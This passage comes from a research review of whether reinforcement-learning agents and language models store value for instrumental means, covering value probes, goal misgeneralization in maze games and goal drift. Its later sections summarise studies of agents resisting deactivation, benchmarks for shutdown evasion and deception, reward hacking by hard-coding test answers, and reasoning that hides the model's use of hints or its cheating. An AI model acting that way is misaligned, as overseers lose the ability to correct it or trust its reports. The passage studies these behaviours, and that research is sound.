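| R1-Distill-1.5B, coding | 0.706 | 0.580 | 0.135 | 0.196 |
| R1-Distill-7B, instruction following | 0.716 | 0.596 | 0.155 | 0.191 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, mathematics (DAPO-Math) | 0.495 | 0.661 | 0.241 | 0.206 |
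| GPT-OSS-120B, tool calling | 0.752 | 0.836 | 0.191 | 0.179 |

The comparison is unequal because the critic receives only the prompt, while the probe also receives activations from an attempt at answering it. In a separate test on Qwen3-4B and mathematics, a probe limited to the prompt's hidden states had a correlation of 0.569, compared with 0.821 for one limited to the reasoning's hidden states. The prompt-only probe therefore seems to do no better than the critic on correlation, although its figure and the critic's come from slightly different evaluations. A few thousand examples are also very little for training a full-size critic, so the critic's results may be due more to the shortage of data than to the limits of critics in general.

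POISE samples two attempts per prompt and takes each one's baseline from the activations of the other, because a baseline must not depend on the attempt it helps to score. When Choi and colleagues instead took the baseline from the attempt being scored, the model averaged 40.7% on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.1% for the two-attempt method.

In full training runs on six kinds of task, POISE narrowly beat PPO with a full-size critic, averaging 58.1% against 57.2% on Qwen3-4B and 49.9% against 49.3% on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model. Choi and colleagues suggest that the critic had trouble learning values for unfinished answers from final scores alone.

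POISE also shows that value can stay decodable when no critic shapes the policy's layers. The probe is a learned value estimate, but its errors never adjust the policy's weights. Every 40 steps, Choi and colleagues compared the probe's predictions with eight new attempts per prompt. Its accuracy held steady on Qwen3-4B, even though the average reward rose from about 0.45 to 0.65 early in the run. They refitted the probe throughout, so the way the network represented value may still have changed.

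The probe estimates only one number per prompt, which is its main limitation for the question of instrumental worth. In the maze, this number would be V at the start, the same quantity that a group average estimates. Choi and colleagues leave estimates for individual tokens to future work. Their results therefore support the claim that value can be decoded, but not that the difference in value between holding the key and not holding it can be.

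### Evidence that the estimates come from pretraining

If a policy trained without a critic contains value estimates, they must have formed during reinforcement learning or existed before it. To find out which, Xu and colleagues compared Qwen-2.5-7B before reinforcement learning with two models trained from it, SimpleRL-Zoo and PPO-Zero. Two separate projects produced these models, both using reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers.

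For each version, they trained a value probe on MATH-500 and noted which neurons it relied on most. They report the overlap between two sets as the number of shared neurons divided by the number of distinct neurons in the two sets combined. The table converts their averages over three early layers into the approximate share of each set that also appears in the other.

| Neurons compared | Expected by chance | Base and SimpleRL-Zoo | Base and PPO-Zero | SimpleRL-Zoo and PPO-Zero |
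|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 1% | 44% | 45% | 38% |
| Top 10% | 10% | 60% | 58% | 53% |
| Top 50% | 50% | 84% | 83% | 81% |

The two trained models share far more value neurons than chance would produce, and each shares slightly more with the base model than with the other. This would be expected if both inherited the neurons from pretraining and then changed separately. The base model had never been through reinforcement learning, so neither a critic nor a group baseline can have created its value neurons. PPO-Zero stayed as close to the base model as SimpleRL-Zoo did, so there is no sign that PPO training reorganised these estimates more than SimpleRL-Zoo's training did.

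Xu and colleagues say only that the two trained models had different training pipelines, which is too little to isolate the effect of training with a critic. PPO critics for language models are also usually separate networks. With a separate critic, even a clean comparison would show only how the critic affects the policy through the advantages, not the effect of a value head that shares the policy's layers.

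The overlap is hard to interpret without two further measurements. The first is the overlap between two probes trained on different answers from the same model. These might also pick out different neurons, so without that figure it is unclear how much of the missing 55% or so reflects training and how much reflects noise in the probes. The second is the overlap for neurons that represent some unrelated quantity. Further training may leave most of a network's features where they were, whatever they represent, and this comparison would show whether value neurons are unusually stable. Even with both measurements, the overlap describes only where the estimates are located, and reinforcement learning may still have made them more accurate.

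Pretraining is a plausible origin for these value estimates. A worked solution that has gone wrong is more likely to continue with a contradiction or a correction, so a model that detects the error can predict the next words better. An estimate formed this way would track whether a text is heading for success in a broad sense. It would predate the reward used in reinforcement learning, so it could not have come from that reward. A critic-free policy may therefore start with estimates of progress, and reinforcement learning may only have to connect them to its actions.

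### Testing whether the network uses value

To test for such a connection, Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of value neurons in one layer of SimpleRL-Zoo's 7-billion-parameter model to zero and had the model solve MATH-500 again. Accuracy fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% over four separate tests, one for each of layers 2 to 5, and to 1.2% in the worst layer. Accuracy was 74.6% when they removed the same number of random neurons, and 76.4% when they removed the neurons that mattered most to a probe for predicting the next token.

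They also checked whether removing the value neurons of layer 2 impaired only reasoning. Accuracy fell from 93.0% to 52.8% on GSM8K and from 82.2% to 66.2% on a set of science questions. Scores on two tests of factual recall changed little, with one rising by 3.6 points and the other falling by 3.0.

These results show that the model's performance depends on these neurons, but not that it does so because they represent value. In the maze, setting the "key in hand" activation to zero could also ruin the agent's behaviour, even if the activation represented only whether the agent had the key. The comparison with factual recall has a similar weakness. Small disruptions can build up over the hundreds of tokens in a mathematics solution, whereas a factual answer may take only a few, so damage to anything that supports long, coherent text could produce the same pattern.

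Xu and colleagues present the experiments as preliminary and list two confounds. Training the probe on a different set of answers might select different neurons. The selected neurons might also coincide with those that have unusually large activations, which can matter to a network for unrelated reasons. They partly addressed the second concern by removing several kinds of neurons and weights already known to be unusually influential. In layer 2, the most harmful of these removals lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 9.4 points, compared with 38.2 points for removing the value neurons. They also thank Nell Watson for an independent, preregistered replication, but do not report its results.

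Another experiment tested whether value neurons and dopamine neurons work together. Removing 20% of value neurons from earlier layers shifted the peaks and dips of one dopamine neuron, while removing 20% of neurons at random left them mostly in place. This suggests the two kinds are connected, although the experiment followed only that one dopamine neuron and removed a much larger share of the network.

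A more direct test would change the value estimate instead of deleting it. If the network uses the estimate to choose, then raising it for a poor line of reasoning should make the model continue with that line, and lowering it for a good one should make the model abandon it. Xu and colleagues call this kind of steering a natural next step. Until someone runs this test, the zeroing results are consistent with the network using value to choose but do not establish that it does.

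### Value without a source

A probe that outputs one number cannot show whether the network stores where the value comes from along with the value itself. An ordinary critic has the same limitation. The studies of language models also scored each attempt with a single reward, usually for a correct answer, so there was only one source to find. A suitable test would need at least two sources. For example, researchers could train an agent whose key fits either a chest or a cabinet, then look for activations that reveal which one makes the key worth having.

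The closest existing evidence comes from agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests whether one such agent plans, meaning that it chooses its next action by predicting and evaluating the consequences of future ones. The agent has no built-in planner or model of how the game works. The researchers looked inside the network for concepts useful for planning, and report three kinds of evidence that the agent has learned such concepts and uses them. They describe this as the first evidence of internal planning in such an agent that doesn't rest on behaviour alone.

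The agent uses a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a network that runs the same layers several times before each move and feeds the output of the last layer back into the first. This gives the agent extra computation that it could use to plan. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) measures the effect of planning by comparing the agent's performance with and without eight extra steps of computation. The benefit appeared within the first 70 million steps of training. It then grew on hard levels and shrank on medium ones, perhaps because the agent no longer needed the extra computation there.

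An agent could plan instead of storing worth. If it can predict where a push leads, it could work out how useful the push is when it needs to, much as the agent with a one-step model could score the new tunnel. Its plan would also contain part of the provenance, because it would connect the push to the box's later position. The plan would not necessarily include the fact that a box on a target earns reward. Of the studies here, the Sokoban work provides the best evidence that a policy uses information about later consequences to choose actions, but it does not show that the policy attaches a value to those consequences.

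It also doesn't show that such plans form without a critic. A "model-free" agent has no explicit model of its environment, but it can still have a critic. The DRC agent in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* learned by an actor-critic method, with a policy head and a value head on the same network. In the Procgen agents, the critic specialised in how one observation follows another, and the actor lost most of that information once it had its own network. The value head may therefore have helped to build the features that the Sokoban agent plans with. Testing this would require training the same network on the same puzzles without a value head and looking for the plans again.

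## Game-playing agents that pursue a means after it stops being useful

An agent's behaviour can provide evidence about its policy when its activations are inconclusive. If an agent collects keys because they open chests, it should stop collecting them once it has enough for every chest. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) tested this with the full version of Keys and Chests. The paper studies goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them for something other than what training rewarded.

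### Keys that no chest needs

The game is a maze with several keys and several chests. The agent picks up a key by touching it, and the key then appears in an inventory in the corner of the screen. If the agent touches a chest while holding a key, the chest opens, the key disappears and the agent gets a reward. Picking up a key earns no reward. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with PPO on randomly generated mazes that had twice as many chests as keys. They then tested it, without further training, on mazes with twice as many keys as chests.

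Langosco and colleagues describe an agent that went out of its way to collect every key in its test mazes before opening the last chest, even though half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys in the inventory display, which it already had, instead of opening the remaining chests. They give no rate for the behaviour, but sum it up as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

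Since the critic plays no part in choosing actions, the tendency to collect surplus keys is a disposition of the policy.

Training had given the policy no reason to learn when to stop. Ignoring discounting, the instrumental worth of one more key is

1 if the agent holds fewer keys than there are chests left, and 0 otherwise.

In a training maze with 3 keys and 6 chests, an agent that has opened u chests has 6 − u left to open and can hold at most 3 − u keys. The remaining chests always outnumber its keys, so every key is worth 1. In a test maze with 6 keys and 3 chests, an agent that already holds 3 keys gains nothing from a fourth. A policy that takes every key and one that takes only the keys it needs would behave identically in the training mazes.

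Discounting does little to discourage detours. Langosco and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.999 per step, so a 50-step detour lowers the value of the next chest by only about 5%.

A critic trained on these mazes could make the same mistake, because the rule "each extra key adds 1 to the value" fits every training maze but overrates the surplus keys in the test mazes. Langosco and colleagues examined the critic in a different game, but not in this one.

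### When the critic and the policy disagree

In CoinRun, the agent runs from left to right past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, which gives a reward of 10. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

They first measured what the critic responded to by averaging its output over 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The average was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. They also calculated which pixels affected the critic's output most. The end wall mattered at least as much as the coin, although they caution that the coin may still have had some influence.

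They then made the end wall permeable. In a typical episode, the critic's value peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall. The agent reached the wall in 114 episodes and kept moving right through it every time. An agent that sought out the states its critic rated highest would have stopped beside the wall or come back after passing through. The critic had learned to associate the wall with reward and the policy had learned to move right, although only the coin had ever given reward.

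Training had never made the policy and the critic agree about what lies beyond the wall. A critic's scores change the policy only for actions the agent has taken, and no training episode had continued past the wall. If Langosco and colleagues had kept training the agent with the permeable wall, the critic's value would have fallen when the agent left the wall, giving that move a negative one-step score. The critic would then have started making the policy less likely to leave the wall, at least until the critic's estimates changed.

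A mismatch between critic and policy is a problem for anyone who saves the critic to explain the policy. The method of combining the two to recover the reward assumes that the critic is accurate for that policy. Someone who consulted only the CoinRun critic would conclude that the agent was heading for the wall. That conclusion would correctly predict the agent's behaviour in every training level, but it would fail once the agent could walk through the wall. Langosco and colleagues add that such mismatches could cause a policy to go wrong even when the critic has learned the true values.

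The evidence comes from one game, but the agent's policy and critic disagreed even though they shared their image-processing layers and so were outputs of largely the same network. When a language model is trained with a critic, the critic is usually a separate network, which has even less in common with the policy.

### How varied training reduces the habit

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a game in which shields have the same role as keys. The agent earns 1 for each apple and loses 1 whenever a monster catches it without a shield. When a monster hits a shielded agent, the monster and one shield disappear. Shields are therefore useful only while there are monsters, and the agent can see whether any remain because the whole board is visible to it.

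Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on episodes of 200 steps. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, but trained agents often destroy them all later. Agents trained on 25 steps kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and ate fewer apples as a result. Agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200, and collected shields no faster than a random agent once the monsters were gone. Seeing some monster-free boards during training was enough to stop them from seeking shields they no longer needed.

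Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, asked how many such situations training needs. Their analysis uses regret, the shortfall between a policy and the best possible one:

regret = best achievable return − the policy's return

Standard training maximises the average return over a fixed mix of levels. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and 1% of the training mazes have surplus keys. A policy that hoards keys but otherwise plays perfectly loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best average can therefore produce this policy, which does badly wherever surplus keys are common.

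The alternative is to minimise the worst-case regret. A second program, the adversary, picks the levels on which the current policy has the most regret. Against a hoarder it would pick only mazes with surplus keys, so their share of the levels would rise from 1% to 100%. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the lowest worst-case regret is also within ε of the best return on any mix of the same levels. They assume that the policy can observe the whole level.

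They tested this on their own version of Keys and Chests. Ordinary mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, while surplus-key mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests. The agent could therefore open at most three chests in either type of maze, and the episode ended when it had opened three or after 128 steps. They defined the proxy goal as a reward of 1 − η for each key and η for each chest, with η between 0 and 1, but never trained an agent on it. Because the proxy is hard to determine exactly, they measured hoarding by the average number of keys the agent carried. With only three chests to open, carrying more than three keys suggests that the agent is collecting too many.

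All the agents trained with PPO for 400 million steps, but the training program chose their mazes in different ways. Surplus-key mazes made up 0.001% to 10% of the underlying mix, with 0% and 100% included for comparison. The table gives the results for three of these selection methods.

| Method | How it chooses mazes | Result on surplus-key mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | Samples at random from the fixed mix | Hoards keys until the share reaches about 10% |
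| ACCEL with exact regret | Keeps and edits mazes with high regret, using a solver to find the best return | Resists hoarding at every positive share tested |
| ACCEL with estimated regret | Does the same, but takes the best return so far as the best possible | Does worse than domain randomization |

The last row shows how much the regret estimate matters. Suppose an agent has never opened more than one of the three chests in a surplus-key maze, and usually opens one. Its estimated regret is 1 − 1 = 0, although its true regret is about 2. The adversary then drops the maze, even though the agent needs to practise on it. The exact version avoids this by checking 21,600 orders of collecting keys and opening chests, which is feasible in a small maze but not in most real tasks.

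ACCEL also needs access to mazes with surplus keys. In the main experiments, its edits moved walls and objects but never changed the number of keys or chests, so it could not create surplus-key mazes from a mix that had none. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues let the edits change those numbers, ACCEL filled its training set with surplus-key mazes even when it started from such a mix.

A policy that stops hoarding keys has not necessarily learned what they are for. It could handle two fixed kinds of maze with a crude rule such as "if there are few chests, ignore spare keys". Agents trained only on mazes with surplus keys did not reach a high return on ordinary ones, which suggests that they had not learned the general relation between keys and chests, although the unfamiliar layouts may also have lowered their return.

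### When the reward function favours a means

All these agents were trained on a correct reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study what happens when the reward function itself rewards a means. Their example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. From there it can reach an instrumental state, where the reward is −1 per step, and then a goal state, which gives a large reward and returns the agent to the common state.

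Suppose the goal gives a reward of 100 and each attempt to leave the common state succeeds 1% of the time. One full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Now suppose a faulty reward function gives 5 in the instrumental state instead of −1. Under this function, staying there earns 5 per step, while the full cycle earns 105/102, or about 1.03. The best policy under the faulty function therefore stays in the instrumental state forever, for a true return of −1 per step, the worst possible.

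Marklund and colleagues describe this confusion of means and ends as a blend of the true reward r and the value V of each state under the best policy:

faulty reward = (1 − β) r + β V

Here V counts future reward relative to the long-run average, and β is the degree of confusion. Rescaling the blend or adding a constant makes no difference. With the numbers above, a β of just over 2% is enough to keep the agent in the instrumental state. The paper proves that any fixed β above zero has this effect once the goal's reward is large enough and the goal is hard enough to revisit.

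Potential-based shaping avoids this trap, because an agent that stays where it is collects nothing more.

Human judgements can produce a faulty reward of this kind. People who compare two short pieces of behaviour tend to prefer the one that leads somewhere promising, even if neither has achieved anything yet. Standard reward learning treats that preference as evidence of immediate reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps in this way, and there is enough data, the learned reward equals V plus a constant. The reward model then estimates value, as a critic would, but training gives the agent that value as reward every time it visits a state. Marklund and colleagues cite an agent that learned to play the game Montezuma's Revenge from such a reward function. It climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there.

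The theorem helps in judging how much harm a policy could do by treating a key as an end, but it is about reward functions and doesn't show whether a policy trained on a correct reward will come to do so. Marklund and colleagues name two conditions for a severe loss: the agent cannot visit the rewarding states often, and it can easily revisit states that are valuable but give little reward. Keys and Chests does not meet the second condition, because each key vanishes from the maze when the agent takes it. An agent that hoards keys eventually runs out of them and loses mainly time. A means that the agent could pursue indefinitely would be more dangerous.

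### Three explanations of hoarding

The simplest explanation is that keys became an end in themselves, so the policy favours whatever brings in more keys, with or without chests. The end would have to be *collecting* keys, because opening a chest uses one up, and an agent that valued *having* keys would leave the chests shut.

Alternatively, the policy may follow a rule of thumb, "go to any key you can reach", which training never corrected because it was never wrong. Such a rule doesn't require estimating what a key is worth.

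The agent might also collect keys only to open chests but misjudge how many it needs. It had never encountered a maze where it could collect too many, so it may not have learned to compare the number of keys with the number of chests.

Calling the behaviour goal misgeneralization does not show that the agent represents a goal internally, since Shah and colleagues say explicitly that their definition doesn't require it. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about people, in whom the same action can come from a goal, a habit or both, so its source is hard to infer from behaviour alone.

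In some episodes, the agent tried to reach the keys shown in its own inventory. This is some evidence against the explanation that it misjudged its need for keys, because it already had those keys and reaching for them could not help it open any chest. The behavior fits a rule triggered by the sight of a key, but it also fits an agent that values collecting keys and can't tell the inventory display from the maze.

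An attraction to keys can also come from outside the task. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested a language-model agent in a grid game where it needed a key to get through a door, and it succeeded every time. In other versions, goal-like objects with no function still influenced its behaviour. The paper suggests that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. This explanation does not apply to the maze-game agent, which learned about keys only from the game.

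### Tests that would separate the explanations

Psychologists call behaviour goal-directed if it changes when either the worth of an outcome or the link between action and outcome changes, as *Navigation through the complex world* (2023) explains. A devaluation test changes the worth of the outcome. It usually has a learning phase, a phase that changes the worth, and a test phase, as *Predictive representations* (2024) describes. A new-route test changes the link between action and outcome by offering another way to get the same outcome.

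*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) proposes two ways to devalue an outcome for an artificial agent. Researchers can set the outcome's reward to zero in a separate phase without announcing the change, or tell the agent that the outcome is now worthless. A maze-playing network cannot understand that message, and if its inputs do not include the reward, it cannot detect that chests no longer give any. Testing it with frozen weights would therefore prove nothing, so researchers need to use the separate phase.

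That phase would start the agent next to a chest, holding a key, so that it could learn about the chest without practising collecting keys. Setting the reward for opening the chest to zero may not be enough, because an agent trained by comparing each attempt with its group's average learns nothing when every attempt earns zero. Researchers could instead give a small reward for leaving the chest shut.

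Researchers would also need to check that the extra training had not damaged the policy in general. They could train the agent from the start with red keys for red chests and blue keys for blue chests, then devalue only the red chests. When tested with no further learning, an agent that takes keys for the sake of the chests should ignore red keys and keep collecting blue ones.

A tabular policy fails this test whether or not it learned from a critic, because the separate phase changes the entries for the chest but not the entry for taking a key. A critic would lower its value for holding a red key, but this would not change the policy until the agent trained on whole mazes again. A policy could pass only if its preference for the key depended on some internal representation of the chest's worth.

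A new-route test should offer a new way of obtaining a key, not just a new path to one. The agents of Langosco and colleagues already found their way to keys through mazes they had never seen, so their habit was not tied to a particular path. The agent must also be able to understand the new method. For example, training could include dispensers that hand out coins or apples, whichever the label shows, and some that are visibly switched off. A dispenser labelled with a key would appear only in the test. If the agent used the working key dispensers but not the switched-off ones, it would be responding to the prospect of a key and not just to the picture.

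Researchers could also use a simpler test of whether the agent misjudges how many keys it needs: start it with different numbers of spare keys. If misjudgment explains the hoarding, the agent should hoard less as the surplus becomes more obvious.

| Test | The key became an end | An uncorrected rule | Misjudged need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devalue the red chests | Keeps taking red keys | Keeps taking red keys | Stops taking red keys |
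| Offer a key from a dispenser | Uses the dispenser | Ignores it, or also tries the ones that are switched off | Uses the dispenser |
| Start with more spare keys | Hoards as before | Hoards as before | Hoards less |

The first two rows together distinguish all three explanations, though no single row does. Even if an agent passed, the result would need careful interpretation because, according to *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, agents can solve simple devaluation tasks in many ways. For instance, an agent that had met worthless chests during training could have learned another rule, to ignore the matching keys. None of these studies ran a devaluation or new-route test on an agent that hoards keys or shields.

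### The missing comparison with critic-free training

None of these studies compared agents trained with and without a critic on the same task. Langosco et al. and Abdel Sadek et al. used PPO, and Shah et al. used V-MPO, which also learns a value function. The experiments show that a policy trained with a critic can keep pursuing a means that is no longer useful, but they don't show whether the critic made this more or less likely.

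Langosco and colleagues suggest that their agent may have learned to pursue keys because keys come up more often than the actual reward. But the agent was never paid for a key, so only the critic could have credited the key before a chest opened. With their settings (λ = 0.95 and a discount factor of 0.999), a chest that opens 30 steps after the agent takes a key has a weight of about 0.21 in the key's score:

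(0.95 × 0.999)³⁰ ≈ 0.21

Most of the credit for the key comes from the critic's predictions. Without a critic, training would credit the key only through the chests the agent later opened.

An agent trained without a critic could hoard keys just as much as one trained with a critic. If the critic is accurate in the training mazes, both methods push the policy towards keys equally hard on average, and neither can correct how it handles surplus keys, because it never meets any in training. If the critic-free agent hoarded less, the likely causes would be errors in the other agent's critic or the effect of value prediction on the layers that critic shares with the policy.

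A useful experiment would train three kinds of agent on the same chest-rich mazes: one with a value head, one with a separate critic, and one whose baseline is the average return of several attempts at the same maze. Researchers would compare how many surplus keys the agents collect at equal training return, over many runs. The experiment needs the agent with the separate critic because a difference between the other two could come from either the value head's scores or its effect on the layers it shares with the policy.

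## Language models: trained habits and purposes worked out in the reasoning

Unlike a maze-playing agent, a language model can be told that it already has enough keys, and it can write out its reasons before it acts. It can therefore arrive at a useful step in two ways. It may take the step out of habit, a disposition that training has fixed in its weights. Or it may work out from the prompt that the step will help, and write this in its reasoning (its "chain of thought"). In that case the purpose is in the text, so the model needs no stored value for the step.

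### One backup with two possible origins

Suppose an agent copies a folder before running a script that renames the 2,000 files in it. The copy matters only if the script goes wrong, so its worth is purely instrumental, like the key's.

A habitual agent makes a copy before running a script that renames files because attempts that began with a copy tended to succeed in training. A planning agent makes one because it reasons that the script could fail halfway and lose the original names, and that a copy would let it start again. It can do this even if training never attached any worth to copies, as long as it knows that scripts can fail and applies that to the task. Its written reasoning also includes the reason the copy is valuable, which a critic's single number omits.

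Adding a sentence to the instructions, such as "The system saves this folder every minute and can restore any file," can tell the two agents apart. This makes the copy useless, so the planning agent should skip it, while the habitual agent should still make it. The instructions could also block copying but offer a tool that records the original names. The planning agent should use the tool, but a habit of copying would not lead the habitual agent to use it. These are verbal versions of the devaluation and new-route tests, and they require no further training.

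An agent that still makes the copy may have misunderstood the instructions. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) makes a related distinction between having the capabilities a task needs and using them to pursue the goal. Researchers could ask the agent separately whether the copy is still necessary. If it answers correctly and copies the folder anyway, habit is the better explanation. Skipping the copy is also ambiguous, because the agent may have learned a more detailed habit, as in the maze.

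Another check is to start a new conversation with nothing carried over. As *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* explains, this clears the context but leaves the weights unchanged. If the model still tends to copy folders, the tendency is in the weights, but reinforcement learning may not have put it there. Human programmers make backups, and a model can learn the habit from its pretraining text.

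The paper proposes a "told copy" to separate the effect of training from the effect of a description. Researchers take the model from before the training in question and put the training examples, or an account of the training, in its context. If the told copy behaves like the trained model, the test can't separate the two effects. If it behaves differently, and it can use such descriptions in other tasks, then training added something that the description did not.

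A critic could influence a habit by affecting which actions training reinforces. It could influence a plan only indirectly, by affecting how well the model learns to reason.

### Habits that form during a task

A language model can also fall into a habit while its weights stay fixed. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether agents give up a means once it has served its purpose. The agents managed a simulated stock portfolio with the lasting goal of minimising the emissions of the companies in it. Their instructions were to maximise profit first, as a step towards that goal, until the fund met a target. They then had to return to the emissions goal and sell their high-emission stocks.

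One measure of failure is the share of high-emission stocks at the end minus the share in a run that had no profit phase. If those shares are 40% and 5%, the agent scores 0.35. Another measure makes the same kind of comparison for new investments.

All four models drifted further from the emissions goal after longer profit phases. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 trading quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's new investments never drifted in 240 runs, and it sold all but a few of its old stocks even after a profit phase of 64 quarters (more than 90,000 tokens). In general, the agents were worse at selling old stocks than at choosing new ones.

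To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with an equally long message repeating one token. Drift was mostly much lower, so the distance from the original instructions was not the main problem. They also replaced the agent's earlier turns with random strings. Agents that had drifted most in the main experiment also tended to do worst here, which suggests that they were imitating the pattern in the transcript. Most of these correlations were not statistically significant, so the explanation is tentative. If it is right, the habit is in the transcript and a new conversation would remove it.

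Those models date from 2024. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) ran a similar test on newer models with the goals in reverse order, so the agents first minimised emissions and then had to switch to maximising profit. The newer models consistently recognised that the goal had changed but often failed to follow the new one. In a 32-step version of the test, only GPT-5.1 consistently eliminated its drift within 10 steps of the switch. A model can therefore state the right purpose while still acting on the old one. Words and actions matched more closely in the earlier study, where the models that drifted most were also the most likely to name the wrong goal when asked.

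### Instrumental behaviour at successive stages of training

Instrumental convergence is the hypothesis that agents with very different goals will seek many of the same means, such as resources or continued operation. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, uses it to explain experiments in which AI agents resisted deactivation or misrepresented what they were doing. He attributes this behaviour to agents with tools and awareness of their situation pursuing a goal, rather than to a survival instinct. On his account, the agents were acting on plans, and training need not have made them value survival.

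In 2025, He and colleagues published InstrumentalEval, a benchmark for testing whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. It has 76 tasks in six categories, including shutdown evasion, deception and self-replication. A second model scores each response from 0 to 1, and the instrumental rate is the share of responses that score at least 0.5.

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, applied the benchmark to 16 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model. Its developers trained it with supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then with DPO on pairs of answers, and finally with reinforcement learning using automatically checked rewards.

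| Stage of training | Instrumental responses out of 76 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 19 | 25.0% |
| DPO | 29 | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, average of nine versions from steps 50 to 450 | about 29 | 38.0% |
| Step 200, the highest of those nine | 35 | 46.1% |
| Step 800 | 17 | 22.4% |
| Final version | 9 | 11.8% |

Alparslan and colleagues conclude that the rate rose during DPO and early reinforcement learning and then fell. The evidence for a rise during reinforcement learning is weak, since the average over the first 450 steps equals the rate after DPO. Step 200 stands out, but it is one of many versions, and two judge models agreed least there, on only 55% of responses. DPO, which uses no critic, explains the rise much better.

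The later fall is more convincing. Between supervised fine-tuning and the final version, 13 tasks stopped producing instrumental responses and 3 started. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. In a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family, the rate fell from 35.5% to 22.4%, as 17 tasks stopped producing instrumental responses and 7 started. Under the same assumption, a split at least that uneven would occur about 6% of the time.

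Alparslan and colleagues suggest that rewards for correct mathematics or code give a model little reason to acquire resources or deceive anyone. They also warn that the model may only have become less likely to express such reasoning. Their limit of 1,024 tokens per response is another reason for caution, because reasoning models often write more than that before they answer. If the later versions reasoned for longer, the judge may have seen less of what they would eventually have done.

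The benchmark mostly measures plans that a model derives from its prompt. One task puts the model in charge of a climate conference that sceptics may disrupt, and the prompt suggests including steps that people might not notice. A model can produce an instrumental plan just by following this prompt, so a high score is weak evidence of what it does without such a suggestion.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for self-preservation through logical inconsistencies in a model's decisions. These inconsistencies could reveal a disposition behind the model's stated reasons. For example, if a model recommends replacing an outdated system but recommends against its own replacement given the same facts, those facts can't explain the difference.

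None of this shows whether a critic matters. Alparslan and colleagues describe the stages of OLMo's training, but they don't name a reinforcement-learning algorithm or compare versions trained with and without a critic. A more informative experiment would be to train two copies of the same DPO model, one with a critic and one with group averages, and then test both on the original tasks and on versions in which the tempting means is useless.

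### Written reasons that did not guide the action

A written reason is good evidence of purpose only if it influenced what the model did. Rewarding outcomes does not ensure this. In one task from *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), a model receives faulty code and tests, and earns reward when its code passes them. It can cheat by storing the expected answers in a table while its reasoning describes a search for the bug. This is reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the developers did not intend.

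The training method is a GRPO-style form of REINFORCE, so it reinforces the misleading description along with the table of answers, just as it reinforced the lamp in the maze. An accurate one-step critic would neither reinforce nor remove a description that had no effect on the result. Running the same task with a critic would show whether this makes a practical difference.

Researchers can test written reasoning by adding a hint to a question and checking whether a model that uses the hint mentions it. Chen and colleagues did this with six kinds of hint. According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), which summarises their results, the models disclosed the hint in well under 20% of the cases where they used it. Reinforcement learning on outcomes increased disclosure at first, but the gains soon levelled off. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, adds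 that reinforcement learning can make models rely more on hints without a matching rise in disclosure.

How much a model's written reasoning reveals depends partly on the difficulty of the task. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models often write out that they intend to cheat when cheating takes exploration and several steps of reasoning, but frequently cheat without mentioning it when cheating is simple. A likely reason is that models use written reasoning as working memory, which they need for a long plan but not for a single inference.

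Working out that a backup is needed takes only one inference, so an agent could do it without writing anything. It may therefore have planned the copy even if it wrote no reason. An agent could also make the copy out of habit and add the familiar justification for backups, so a written reason doesn't prove that it planned.

Editing the reasoning gives better evidence. Lanham and colleagues inserted mistakes into models' reasoning or paraphrased it, then checked whether the answers changed. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* reports that models varied widely in how much they depended on their written reasoning, and that larger, more capable models seemed to depend on it less. It also describes later work in which this dependence was stronger on harder problems and in models trained specifically to reason, whatever their size. In the backup example, researchers could change "the script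 could fail" to "the script cannot fail" and see whether the agent still makes the copy.

### Less informative reasoning in a newer model

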